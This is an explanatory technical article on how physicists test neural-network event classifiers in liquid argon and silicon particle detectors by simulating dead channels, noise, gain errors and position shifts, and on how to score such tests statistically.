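# Testing neural-network event classifiers in particle physics with simulated detector faults

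## How particle detectors produce the data that neural networks classify

Particle physics experiments record far more signals than people could sort by eye, so many use neural networks to sort them. An event classifier is a model that assigns a recorded interaction, track or detector signal to a class such as "muon neutrino" or "background". Physicists train these models mostly on simulated events from a detector that works as designed, or nearly so. Real detectors have dead channels, noisy channels, gaps between modules and slightly distorted electric fields. To measure how much such flaws affect a classifier, a physicist can run a fault test, which involves adding a simulated detector fault to a set of events, running the trained classifier on them, and comparing its outputs with those for the same events without the fault. Some papers call this an "attack", a term from computer security,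 although the person adding the fault is almost always a physicist testing the network.

This section follows one event from the detector to the classifier's answer, showing where a fault can enter. The event is a muon neutrino interacting in a liquid argon time projection chamber (LArTPC), a detector that images tracks by drifting electrons through liquid argon to a readout plane. The hardware figures come from MicroBooNE, a LArTPC at Fermilab in Illinois with about 85 tonnes of argon in its active volume. The classifier figures come mostly from the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), a far larger successor.

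### From the neutrino to the wires

A neutrino has no electric charge, so it leaves no track. Physicists most want to select charged-current interactions, in which the neutrino strikes an argon nucleus and turns into a charged particle of its own flavour: a muon for a muon neutrino, an electron for an electron neutrino. The muon travels through the liquid in a long, nearly straight line, knocking electrons off argon atoms. Acciarri, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Noise Characterization and Filtering in the MicroBooNE Liquid Argon TPC*, modelled an ideal track of this kind with 5,300 free electrons per millimetre. The argon also gives off a flash of light, which photomultiplier tubes detect within tens of nanoseconds and which gives the time of the interaction.

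An electric field of 273 volts per centimetre then pulls the electrons towards the readout at 1.114 mm per microsecond. Electrons from the far side of the detector, 2.56 m away, take 2.3 milliseconds to arrive, according to *Search for an anomalous excess of inclusive charged-current $\nu_e$ interactions* (2021). The delay after the flash gives the distance, so an electron that arrives 898 microseconds late started one metre from the wires. Converting the delay to a distance accurately depends on knowing the field. *Design and Construction of the MicroBooNE Detector* (2016) gives a drift time of 1.6 milliseconds for a field of 500 volts per centimetre, so anyone who used that value to analyse data taken at 273 volts per centimetre would put nearly every deposit at the wrong distance.

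Three planes of parallel wires, spaced 3 mm apart within each plane, stand at the end of the drift. The electrons pass the first two planes, where they induce a pulse that swings both positive and negative, and land on the third, where the pulse has a single sign and its area measures the charge. The wires run at a different angle in each plane, so each plane gives a different view of the same event. Pulses on the first two planes have peaks two or three times smaller than those on the third, so noise affects them more.

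Each of the 8,256 wires has its own amplifier, placed in the liquid argon to reduce electronic noise. A converter outside samples the signal two million times a second and stores each sample as a 12-bit number. One event lasts 4.8 milliseconds, or 9,600 samples per wire. According to *Neutrino Event Selection in the MicroBooNE Liquid Argon Time Projection Chamber* (2020), this window opens 1.6 milliseconds before the trigger and closes 3.2 milliseconds after it, so it also catches cosmic rays that cross the detector around the same time. The samples from all the wires form an image, with wire number along one axis and time along the other.

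Some newer designs replace the wires with a grid of small pads, or pixels, each of which gives two coordinates at once. In *Enhancing Neutrino Event Reconstruction with Pixel-Based 3D Readout*, Adams, Del Tutto and colleagues (2019) estimate that pixels need two or three orders of magnitude more channels than wires for the same resolution. In their idealised simulation, classification was better with pixels in almost every case. Pixel readout should also lose less data when a channel dies, since a dead wire blanks a whole column of one view, while a dead pad blanks only the strip of argon in front of it.

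### From the wires to a score

Software usually processes the raw samples before the network gets them. It first filters out noise and undoes the smearing from the field and the electronics, a step physicists call deconvolution. In DUNE's chain, it then fits a bell curve to each peak in the signal and records the peak as a "hit". In *Neutrino interaction classification with a convolutional neural network*, the DUNE Collaboration (2020) turned these hits into three 500-by-500 pixel maps, which are two-dimensional images of the charge in each view. Each pixel covers about 5 mm.

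Many muon tracks are longer than the 2.5 m that such an image spans, so the software has to choose which 500 wires to keep. It scans from the upstream end and starts the image at the first wire for which fewer than five of the next 20 wires are empty. This rule is sensible for a healthy detector, but in principle five adjacent dead wires just beyond the interaction point would make the test fail. The image would then start a few wires too late, and the interaction point would be cut off before the network processed the image.

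The classifier is a convolutional neural network. It passes small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern, then passes further filters over the results, through dozens of layers. Its main output is four scores that add up to 1, one each for the charged-current interactions of muon, electron and tau neutrinos and one for neutral-current interactions, in which the neutrino leaves again and no charged partner appears. The analyst sets a threshold and keeps every event whose muon-neutrino score exceeds it. The events most often kept by mistake are neutral-current events with a charged pion, whose track can look much like a muon's. The DUNE Collaboration reported that, in simulation, its network selected up to 96% of muon-neutrino interactions, and over 90% at energies above 2 GeV. Work on pixel readout also classifies images of events. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models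 for Neutrino Event Classification in High-Energy Physics*, Sagar, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated a detector with 5 mm pixels, made two 512-by-512 maps per event and had models assign each event to one of three classes.

These images are almost empty. Adams and colleagues found that, on average, about 0.09% of the pixels in their two-dimensional images held any charge. If noise produced a false signal in one pixel in a thousand, there would be about as many false signal pixels as true ones.

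Silicon pixel trackers, which surround the collision points at the Large Hadron Collider, pose a smaller classification problem than LArTPCs. A charged particle crosses a thin silicon sensor almost instantly and frees charge that collects on a few neighbouring pixels, each well under a millimetre across. The network receives this cluster as a grid of charge values and may only have to distinguish one particle from two close together. One dead pixel in a cluster of four removes a quarter of the pixels, whereas one dead wire in a LArTPC removes one column in 500 from one of three views.

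### Why the labels come from simulation

Training a classifier requires millions of events with known labels. Real neutrino events have no such labels, so the training events are simulated. One program generates the interaction, a second follows the particles through the argon, and a third simulates the drift, the wires and the electronics. For *Reconstruction of atmospheric neutrinos in DUNE's horizontal-drift far-detector module* (2026), Abbaslu, Abd Alrahman and colleagues produced about 12 million events this way, with detector settings informed by measurements on DUNE's prototypes. They left out cosmic-ray muons, which are very rare so deep underground, and natural radioactivity, which matters at lower energies. Adams and colleagues simulated no detector effects at all, which was reasonable because they wanted a like-for-like comparison of two readouts.

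The nominal sample consists of events simulated with the detector working as designed. A detector variation is a sample simulated with one property changed, such as the noise level or the purity of the argon.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the training and test events come from the same simulation. The DUNE Collaboration split a single simulated sample of 3.2 million events into training, validation and test parts, and measured the final performance on a separate simulated sample. This procedure detects whether a network has memorised its training events, but it cannot detect an error in the simulation because the test events contain the same error.

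In an early MicroBooNE study, *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Neutrino Events*, Acciarri, Adams and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find neutrinos among cosmic rays. They used real cosmic-ray images, so that the noise and dead wires would be genuine, and overlaid simulated neutrinos on half of them. They noted that a network trained this way might learn to recognise simulated signals rather than neutrinos. At a score threshold of 0.95, they expected to keep 50% of neutrino events, but the efficiency was lower on real neutrino candidates selected by a conventional method. The comparison is loose, because some candidates were not neutrinos and some did not match the type of event in the training sample. Still, the team suspected that the simulated detector response differed from the actual one, which seems the natural explanation.

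### What a fault does to the input

Detector faults are many, but they can change a classifier's input in only three ways.

- **True signal goes missing.** A dead channel is a readout channel that reports no signal, and a masked channel is one that the operators have switched off or zeroed on purpose. A crack is a gap between detector modules, or some other region without instruments, where signal is lost.
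- **False signal appears.** A hot pixel is a readout element that reports signal when no particle has passed.
- **True signal moves or changes size.** Space charge is a build-up of slow positive ions that bends the electric field in a drift detector, so that recorded tracks appear in the wrong place.

MicroBooNE had all of these faults, except that it had noisy wires instead of hot pixels. About 10% of its channels did not work. In their noise paper, Acciarri and colleagues traced 287 of them to what was probably one wire touching many wires of the neighbouring plane. Of these, 259 gave no signal and 28 were very noisy. The shorted wires also collected electrons that should have drifted past, so nearby wires in the other planes recorded pulses that were too small. A single mechanical fault had therefore produced missing, false and rescaled signals. Another 224 channels had amplifiers set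 to about a third of the intended gain, but the team could correct their signals in software.

### Attacks, random faults and fixed faults

In machine-learning security, an attack implies an adversary who gains by altering a picture so that a network misclassifies it. Although nobody gains by fooling a neutrino detector, physicists have adopted the vocabulary and some of the methods because deliberately searching for errors is a good way to find a network's weaknesses before real detector data exposes them. The results need careful reading, however, because "attack" covers very different kinds of perturbation.

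A random fault differs from event to event. MicroBooNE's amplifiers, for example, sometimes saturated and gave no signal for part of an event, probably because currents in the argon moved the wires. A test of random faults should sample many of them and average over the results. A systematic fault, such as a shorted wire or an error in the charge scale, is the same in every event, so averaging does not remove it. Acciarri and colleagues tested a charge-scale error in their neural-network study by rescaling the charge of the simulated neutrinos but not that of the cosmic rays. A shift of 5%, about the limit of what they thought plausible, changed the score by a tenth or more in fewer than 10% of events, while shifts of around 30% lowered the scores noticeably.

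Unlike both of these, a worst-case perturbation is an input change that an optimisation procedure has selected, within a stated limit, to make the classifier wrong. A real detector may never produce it. A classifier can therefore do well against thousands of random faults and badly against a worst-case perturbation of the same size.

### Efficiency, purity and AUC

The usual measures of a classifier come from a table that compares true classes with assigned ones. The numbers below are invented.

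| Invented example | Classified as muon neutrino | Classified as background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True muon neutrino | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True background | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Efficiency is the share of true signal that the classifier selects: 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Purity is the share of the selected events that is true signal: 900 of 1,100, or about 82%. Purity depends on how common the background is. With 20,000 background events and the same classifier, 2,000 would get through and purity would fall to 31%, although the network had not changed at all. (Some papers use the same words at a finer level. For Abbaslu and colleagues, purity is the share of the hits in one reconstructed particle that belong to the matching true particle.)

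Both figures also depend on the threshold. Raising it usually improves purity but lowers efficiency. MicroBooNE's three-view network could keep 90% of neutrino events and reject 75% of cosmic-ray events, or keep 85% and reject 85%, or keep 60% and reject 99%. Acciarri and colleagues expected a real analysis to need the last of these, because cosmic-ray events vastly outnumber neutrino events. The area under the curve (AUC) of signal efficiency against the share of background accepted summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Straight lines through MicroBooNE's three points and the two ends of the curve enclose an area of about 0.90. An experiment runs at one threshold, often at the extreme end of the curve, and a fault may worsen performance there even if the AUC stays high.

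A systematic uncertainty is the error that physicists assign to a measurement because they know the detector or the simulation imperfectly. Suppose dead channels lower the true efficiency in the table from 90% to 87%, but the analyst trusts the simulation and still divides by 90%. Ignoring background, the analyst would estimate 967 neutrinos from 870 selected events, when there were actually 1,000. Ten times more data would shrink the statistical error bars but leave the 3% error unchanged. To estimate such errors, physicists run the classifier on detector variations as well as on the nominal sample and measure how much the result changes.

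## How a simulated fault test is built and scored

To run a classifier on faulty events, a physicist first needs an exact rule for making them. If $x$ is a clean event, the rule is an operator $T$ that returns a faulty copy $x'$:

$$x' = T(x;\, s,\, r)$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the fault, such as the number of dead wires or the size of a gain error. The random draw $r$ determines the details that $s$ does not, such as which wires die. At $s = 0$ the operator should return the event unchanged. This is worth checking in the code because a rounding step that runs only on the faulty copies can be mistaken for an effect of the fault.

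For a fault that comes and goes, the physicist draws a new $r$ for every event. A shorted wire stays where it is, so the physicist draws $r$ once and applies the same fault to the whole sample. Confusing the two cases gives misleading error bars. If the simulated shorted wire moves from event to event, its effect averages out and appears mild and very stable, whereas a real one may be harmless or may cross the busiest part of the detector.

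### Four fault operators

Let $x_{w,t}$ be the signal on wire $w$ at time sample $t$. A channel mask multiplies each wire by 0 or 1:

$$x'_{w,t} = m_w(r)\, x_{w,t}, \qquad m_w \in \{0, 1\}$$

The severity is the number of zeros, but their arrangement also matters. In *DNN-based Signal Processing for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers*, Bhat, Putnam and colleagues (2025) masked bands of adjacent wires in simulated images from SBND and ICARUS, two LArTPCs at Fermilab. The band widths followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 wires and a standard deviation of 5. The wires are 3 mm apart, so a ten-wire band can hide a continuous 3 cm of a track, while ten scattered dead wires leave ten small gaps.

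Additive noise has the form

$$x'_{w,t} = x_{w,t} + s\, n_{w,t}(r)$$

where $n$ has a standard deviation of 1. It can be independent on every wire, or coherent, meaning that all the wires on one electronics board share the same fluctuation. Simulated events usually contain noise already, and independent noise adds in quadrature. To raise an existing noise level by 20%, one has to add fresh noise of $\sqrt{1.2^2 - 1} = 0.66$ times that level. Adding 0.2 times the level would raise the total by only 2%.

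A gain change rescales the signal:

$$x'_{w,t} = \left(1 + s\, g_w(r)\right) x_{w,t}$$

The random factor $g$ can be the same for a whole event or plane, or differ between channels. For ICARUS, Bhat and colleagues varied the gain of each wire plane with a standard deviation of 10%. For SBND, they rescaled individual pixels with a standard deviation of 5%, and also rescaled whole events. A shared error changes a track's total charge much more than independent errors do. For a long track of 400 equally bright pixels, independent 5% errors change the total by about 0.25%, while a shared 5% error changes it by 5%.

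Finally, a position shift moves each deposit of charge from its true position $p_i$ to

$$p'_i = p_i + s\, u(p_i)$$

where $u$ is a map of displacements, for example from a model of space charge. The charge itself stays the same. On a finished image, the moved charge rarely lands exactly on a pixel, so the code has to divide it among neighbouring pixels. This blurs the track slightly, and a careful tester checks that the blur alone does not change the classifier's answers.

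The same idea works on a signal that has only a time axis. *Enhancing Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay Sensitivity of Liquid-Xenon Time Projection Chamber* (2026) describes two such operators. One stretches a simulated pulse by a random percentage, and the other adds Gaussian noise at every time sample. The paper uses them to alter training events, but they would work equally well in a fault test.

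### Editing the finished image

An operator is easiest to apply to the network's input image. Bhat and colleagues did this for SBND by masking bands of wires, smearing images with a Gaussian to imitate the spreading of the electron cloud, and rescaling pixels to imitate gain errors. Their network labels each pixel as signal or noise instead of classifying whole events, but the same edits would work on a classifier's pixel map.

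But a real wire goes dead before the software processes its signal. *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors* (Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the processing for SBND and ICARUS. The software first subtracts the noise common to wires on the same board. It then deconvolves the signals across the wires and along the time axis. Before looking for hits, it discards everything outside the regions that seem to contain charge.

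A dead wire can disturb several of these steps. It contributes nothing to the estimate of the common noise, so the correction to its neighbours may be worse. Deconvolution across wires combines the signals of adjacent wires, so one missing signal can alter the charge calculated for the wires on either side. A mask drawn on the finished image blanks the dead wire but leaves its neighbours unchanged. It also can't affect which wires are chosen for a DUNE pixel map, because that choice has already been made. An image-level test will therefore tend to understate the effect of dead wires.

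Adding noise to the finished image can overstate or understate the effect of real noise. Real processing removes much of the coherent noise and discards small pulses, so the edited image may contain false pixels that the network would never receive. But noise can also make the hit finder miss a weak true pulse or merge two pulses into one, and editing the image does not reproduce these errors.

Even a simple rescaling step can change what a test measures, depending on whether the fault is added before or after it. In the liquid-xenon study, the software scales every waveform to unit area before the network receives it. A uniform 5% gain error added before this step cancels exactly, while the same error added afterward gives the network an input that the detector could not produce.

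### Reshaping simulated wire signals

A physicist can also change the digitised signals on the wires and run the later software on them. In *Novel Approach for Evaluating Detector-Related Uncertainties in a LArTPC Using MicroBooNE Data*, Abratenko, An and colleagues (2021) measured how real pulses differ from simulated ones, then reshaped the simulated pulses to match.

They started from cosmic-ray muons that crossed one end of the drift region, because the flash of light and the geometry together fix the distance of such a track from the wires. They fitted a bell curve to each pulse, which gave it a charge $Q$ and a width $\sigma$. They then took the ratio of data to simulation for both quantities, as a function of drift distance, of position in the plane of the wires, and of two track angles. (For one angle they used only the charge ratio, since the width barely depended on it.)

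To modify a simulated neutrino event, their software looks up the ratios for each energy deposit behind a pulse and averages them, weighted by energy. This gives the pulse a new charge $Q'$ and width $\sigma'$. The software then multiplies the waveform at each time $t$ by

$$\text{scale}(t) = \frac{\sum_j G(t;\, t_j, Q'_j, \sigma'_j)}{\sum_j G(t;\, t_j, Q_j, \sigma_j)}$$

where $G$ is a bell curve centred on $t_j$ with area $Q_j$, and the sums run over any pulses that overlap. Take a single pulse that keeps its charge but becomes 10% wider. The factor is 0.91 at the peak and 1.29 at two original widths from the peak, so the pulse gets lower in the middle and higher in the tails. MicroBooNE overlays its simulated neutrinos on real cosmic-ray data, and the software leaves alone the parts of a waveform that are mostly real.

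The change is made to waveforms that have already been through the noise filter and the deconvolution, so it affects only hit finding and later steps. Because the method also skips simulating drifting electrons, it is about ten times faster than a full simulation.

The team checked the method in two ways. First, they measured the pulses again in the modified simulation, and the results agreed with the intended values to within 2%. The second check is more convincing because it compares the method with the full simulation it is meant to replace. The team fully simulated muons with the constant for diffusion along the drift direction cut in half, treated them as real data, and derived the ratios from them. They then applied these ratios to ordinary simulated neutrinos. The modified neutrinos matched neutrinos fully simulated with the halved constant across a range of reconstructed quantities.

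Because the method takes the severity from data, it captures differences between the detector and the simulation even when nobody knows their cause. The team also tried it on electromagnetic showers, which look very different from the muon tracks used to derive the ratios. The modifications typically changed the means and widths of the energy-loss and mass peaks by 1–2%, and by up to 6% in one case, which is about the size of the difference between data and simulation.

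Because the method multiplies existing pulses, it cannot create a false pulse on a wire with no signal or move a track sideways. MicroBooNE uses separate variations for the drift field, the recombination of electrons with argon ions, and the light signal. Above about 80 degrees, pulses are no longer bell-shaped, so the team extrapolated from the largest deviation at smaller angles. The ratios describe the detector as it was in 2016, so they cannot be used to predict the effect of losing another 5% of the channels.

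### Simulating the fault from the start

In a full simulation, the physicist changes a detector parameter and repeats every simulation step from the electrons' drift onwards. Bhat and colleagues did this for ICARUS. They varied the noise level with a standard deviation of 5% and the amplifier's shaping time by 0.05 around 1.3 microseconds. They also drew the electron lifetime, which measures how long electrons survive impurities in the argon, from a range of 2 to 10 milliseconds. Even for ICARUS, they imitated dead wires by masking the images.

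This route lets every later step react to the fault. It is slow, so the samples are often small, and it includes only the physics built into the model. For example, the simplest model of a dead wire sets the wire's signal to zero, which leaves out the charge that shorted wires like MicroBooNE's take from wires in the other planes.

A sensible compromise is to scan many faults at the image level, then run the few most harmful ones through the full chain. Where the two results disagree, the full chain is usually more reliable. The scan can miss faults that do damage mostly through how the software handles them, so the full runs should also include some faults that looked harmless in the scan.

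### Running the test

A fair test changes only the event. The physicist therefore freezes the network's weights, any constants that scale the inputs, and the score threshold, which is easy to forget. If a fault lowers every score by 0.05, the ranking of events and therefore the AUC stay the same, but a selection that requires a score above 0.95 loses every event. Retuning the threshold on the faulty sample would hide this failure, and a running experiment cannot retune it that way unless it has labelled faulty events.

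For this reason, the AUC should appear alongside a result at the working point. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026), a study of optimised perturbations, reports both the AUC and the signal efficiency at a fixed rate of background rejection. That efficiency can also be misleading, because the threshold moves if the tester recalculates the rejection rate on faulty events.

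Each faulty event should have a fault-free copy with the same interaction, the same particles and, where possible, the same noise. For *Search for an anomalous excess of inclusive charged-current ν_e interactions*, MicroBooNE physicists re-simulated the same events under each detector variation. They estimated the remaining statistical error with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing events at random from the common set, applying the selection to both versions and recording the difference. The spread of these differences shows how well the sample determines the effect of the fault. The estimated detector uncertainty still had spikes at very low and very high energies, largely because few simulated events fell there.

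The severity of a simulated fault should range from zero to the values measured in the detector, and then beyond them. Bhat and colleagues raised the noise in ICARUS by 20%, four standard deviations above the average in their simulation. They also lowered the electron lifetime to 2.5 milliseconds, worse than in any data ICARUS uses for physics. Tests at these extremes can show how much worse a fault can get before the network fails, which a test at the measured value cannot. They do not predict how the network will perform in normal running.

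When a sweep compares two networks, severity must be defined the same way for both. In *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks*, Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) studied small classifiers for use inside a pixel-detector chip, where radiation can flip bits. The classifiers sort clusters of charge into three classes by the particle's momentum and charge. The team flipped a growing fraction of the input bits and averaged the results of five random draws at each point. Without flips, a network built from logic gates had a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 81%, and a conventional network had 80%. With about 10% of the bits flipped, they fell to 47% and 36%, compared with 33% for guessing.

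The logic network clearly did better, but flipping 10% of the bits did not damage the two networks' inputs equally. The logic network takes 1,400 bits, each recording whether a quantity exceeds one of 100 thresholds. The conventional network takes fourteen 8-bit numbers, or 112 bits, and flipping the leading bit of one changes it by half its range. Bileska and colleagues made the right comparison for a chip designer if every stored bit is equally likely to flip, but it does not show which network would better tolerate an equal error in the measured charge.

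The test also needs repeating with the fault in different places and with networks trained from different seeds. (A training seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training events.) If these sources of variation are independent, the standard error of the average loss is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{place}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{event}}^2}{N}}$$

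for $K$ fault positions, $M$ trained networks and $N$ events. Suppose the loss varies from one position to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five positions, the error is at least 0.9 points, even with a billion events. A physicist who already knows which channels are dead should use that map instead, because the average over imaginary positions is then beside the point.

Finally, the physicist retrains the network with faulty events in the training sample and repeats the test, using fault draws that did not occur in training. The new test must also include clean events, because retraining may have made the network worse at classifying them.

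### An example with paired events

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 87% of 10,000 simulated events when they are clean, and 84% of the same events with a simulated detector fault.

| Invented example | Right under the fault | Wrong under the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 8,200 | 500 | 8,700 |
| Wrong when clean | 200 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Total | 8,400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

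The accuracy falls by 3 points because 5% of the events go from correctly to incorrectly classified and 2% go the other way. At least 7% of the predictions have therefore changed. The share may be higher, because some of the 1,100 events misclassified both times may have moved from one wrong class to another. Some papers report the share of changed predictions as the fooling ratio.

The 200 events that turned right are not reassuring. The network was probably unsure about them, and the fault happened to push them to the correct class. They may also differ from the 500 that turned wrong. If the losses are mostly at low energy and the gains at high energy, the measured energy spectrum changes shape, but the drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 300 events.

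To find the error on the 3-point loss, count each event that turns wrong as +1, each that turns right as −1, and all the others as 0. The average is 0.03 and the average square is 0.07, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.07 - 0.03^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0026$$

or 0.26 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the two samples as independent would get

$$\text{SE}_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13 + 0.84 \times 0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0050$$

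or 0.50 points. Pairing helps because 9,300 events are right both times or wrong both times, and they cancel in the difference. To reach the same precision with separate samples, the analyst would need about 36,000 events in each.

With 10,000 events, either method easily detects the 3-point loss. With 1,000 events, the paired error is 0.83 points, so the loss is 3.6 times the error. The independent error is 1.57 points, so a real 3-point loss could be mistaken for a fluctuation. Neither error includes variation between fault positions or training seeds.

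### When the shape of the noise changes the ranking

Two noise operators of equal strength can lead to opposite conclusions about which method is robust, as *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (Brand, Slabbert and colleagues, 2026) shows. Unlike an event classifier, an anomaly detector learns only what background looks like, then scores each event by how unusual it is. An AUC can still be calculated from these scores.

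The team used simulated collisions that each produced two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A neural network from earlier work had compressed each jet into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. In the main tests, each jet had 16 numbers, so each event had 32. The team fitted each method to ordinary background events and tested it on a mixture of background and three hypothetical new particles. They added noise only during testing and gave every method the same noisy events.

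Their isotropic noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in all 32 coordinates. Their geometry-respecting noise is larger in the coordinates where background events vary more:

$$\sigma_i = \sigma\, \frac{b_i}{\sqrt{\langle b^2 \rangle}}$$

where $b_i$ is the spread of the background in coordinate $i$ and $\langle b^2 \rangle$ is the average of $b_i^2$ over all coordinates. The total noise power is therefore the same in both cases.

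An invented example with two coordinates shows how isotropic and geometry-respecting noise differ. The background has a spread of 0.4 in one coordinate and 0.1 in the other, and $\sigma$ is 0.3. Isotropic noise is three-quarters of the natural spread in the wide coordinate but three times the spread in the narrow one, where it pushes ordinary events far outside the background. Geometry-respecting noise is 0.41 in the wide coordinate and 0.10 in the narrow one, about equal to the natural spread in both.

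At $\sigma = 0.3$, the share of the clean AUC that three of the methods kept was as follows.

| Method | Clean AUC | Share kept, isotropic noise | Share kept, geometry-respecting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.879 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Quantum-inspired spiking network | 0.827 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The nearest-neighbour method scores an event by its distance from the closest background events. It was among the most fragile methods under isotropic noise, with an AUC of 0.501, about the same as guessing, but among the most robust under geometry-respecting noise. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an event lies from the centre of the background, in units of the background's spread, and allows for correlations. It did badly under both kinds of noise. Even the geometry-respecting noise is independent from one coordinate to the next,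 so it disturbs combinations of coordinates that hardly vary in the background, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those combinations the most weight.

The spiking network, whose artificial neurons exchange pulses, runs on an ordinary computer. It kept nearly all of its AUC under both kinds of noise, but it started from a lower value. As Brand and colleagues acknowledge, measuring the share of AUC kept favours methods that start low. The network's AUC under geometry-respecting noise was 0.79, just below the nearest-neighbour method's 0.80. The share kept is also misleading because it doesn't fall to zero when a method loses all its ability. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a method that started at 0.891 would still keep 56%.

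The ranking also depended on severity. The team also tested an otherwise identical spiking network with standard neurons. With geometry-respecting noise of 0.1, the standard network was still ahead, with an AUC of 0.847 against 0.826. It was behind at 0.15 (0.812 against 0.823) and further behind at 0.3 (0.690 against 0.788), so a test at a single severity could have favoured either network.

A classifier can also appear robust because it gives every event the same score, whatever the fault. To rule this out, the team blended increasing proportions of a background event into each signal event, without adding noise. The quantum-inspired network's AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.5 as the signal disappeared, so its scores did depend on the physics. This check takes little work, and researchers ought to run it whenever a classifier appears unusually stable in a fault test.

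Brand and colleagues call the geometry-respecting version of the noise fair and the collapse under isotropic noise an artefact. The geometry-respecting version is easier on distance-based methods, but neither version comes from a measured detector fault. The noise also varies randomly from event to event, whereas an error in the energy scale would shift all events together. The study covers only one dataset and one way of compressing it.

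More importantly, the team perturbed the latent representation rather than any detector channels. If $E$ is the network that compresses a jet $x$, and $T$ is the effect of a fault on that jet, they tested $E(x)$ plus noise, whereas a real fault would produce $E(T(x))$. A dead region in the detector would remove particles from the jet before compression, which might move the 32 numbers in a direction that neither kind of noise tends to produce. Testing this would require applying the fault to the particles in the jets, compressing the jets again and measuring how the numbers change.

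## Dead channels, masked regions and cracks between modules

Neighbouring channels in a detector share chips, cables and power supplies, so they tend to fail together. A fault test that disables a realistic number of channels in an unrealistic arrangement can give misleading results, because a classifier that works with many small gaps may fail with one large gap.

### How channels go dead

Visual inspection missed the touching wires that caused many of MicroBooNE's dead channels, according to *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* (2020). The team later sent test pulses through the electronics and found 862 unusable channels: 433 in the first plane, 98 in the second and 331 in the third. Because the planes differ so much, a test that disables 10% of the wires in each one only roughly matches this detector.

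Silicon trackers also lose channels in blocks. *Commissioning and Performance of the CMS Pixel Tracker with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2009) lists the failures during a 2008 run of CMS, a general-purpose experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. In the barrel, the cylindrical part around the beam, 100 readout chips were not working. Eighty were on eight modules with broken wire bonds or missing high-voltage connections, 16 were on a single dead module, and the other four were scattered. In the endcaps, at either end of the barrel, one shorted power cable disabled six of the 192 panels.

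Operators also switch channels off on purpose. The CMS team disabled 280 pixels that fired more than once per thousand triggers, which removed a source of false signals but left holes. Masking can also be automatic and temporary. Bower's *Performance of CMS Pixel Tracker During Run 3* reports that in late 2022 the system was masking 10% of the channels in the innermost barrel layer this way. Adjusting the timing of the data links cut this to 2%, so a map of masked channels can go out of date even when no sensor has broken or been repaired.

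### What a gap does to an event

A dead wire in a LArTPC hides a strip of argon in one view, while the other two views still record the charge. How much of a track is lost depends on the particle's direction. A muon that crosses a band of dead wires at right angles leaves a track in two pieces, but one travelling along the wires may fall almost entirely inside the band and vanish from that view.

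A gap in a muon track can change the particle's apparent type. Longer muon tracks are easier to tell from charged-pion tracks, because pions often stop or strike a nucleus early. If the software treats the two pieces of a broken track as separate particles, each piece is shorter and looks more like a pion than the whole track would. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* notes that a large enough gap can also stop the software from reconstructing the track at all.

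An electron in argon, by contrast, produces a broad shower, because it radiates photons, which turn into pairs of electrons and positrons that radiate in turn. A dead band rarely hides the whole shower, but the missing charge makes the shower's energy look too low.

The worst place for a gap is next to the interaction point. In an electron-neutrino interaction, the electron's shower starts at that point. In a common background, a neutral-current interaction produces a neutral pion, which decays almost at once into two photons. A photon leaves no trace until it converts into an electron-positron pair, typically after about 20 cm. Physicists recognise photons by the empty space before the shower and by the charge in the shower's first few centimetres, where a pair leaves about twice as much as a single electron.

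If ten adjacent wires are dead just beyond the interaction point and an electron crosses them at right angles, the first 3 cm of its shower are lost. This is the most informative part, and its loss leaves a gap between the interaction point and the rest of the shower. A photon that converts within the same 3 cm can produce the same picture, and about 14% of photons do so if the average distance to conversion is 20 cm. A classifier trained without examples of dead wires may well assign the electron-neutrino event to the neutral-current class.

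The other views can resolve this if their wires are working at that spot. If 10% of the wires in each of three views are dead, independently of the other views, the interaction point lies on a dead wire in at least one view in 27% of events, but in all three views in only 0.1%. Most of these events therefore still contain the necessary information. Only a test can show whether a trained network uses it.

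### The same 10%, arranged differently

Suppose a plane has 2,000 wires, 200 of them dead, and a track crosses 200 consecutive wires. The track is equally likely to start at any of the 1,801 positions that let it fit inside the plane.

If the dead wires are scattered at random, the track loses 20 wires on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, and practically every track loses at least one. But most of the holes are only one wire wide, and only about one track in six has a hole of three wires or more.

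If all the dead wires are instead in one central block, from wire 901 to wire 1,100, a track touches the block only if it starts between wires 702 and 1,100, which is 399 of the 1,801 possible positions. These tracks lose 100 wires on average, or half their length, and the other 78% are whole. Because a track is no longer than the block, the block removes one end rather than cutting the track in two. In about 11% of all tracks, the missing end is the start, where the interaction point may be.

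Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. Twenty separate blocks of ten wires, placed at random, leave about 10% of tracks whole.

| Arrangement of 200 dead wires | Tracks left whole | Average loss in a damaged track | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wires at random | Almost none | 20 wires | Many holes of 3 mm |
| Twenty random blocks of ten | About 10% | 22 wires | One to three holes of about 3 cm |
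| One central block | 78% | 100 wires | One end missing |

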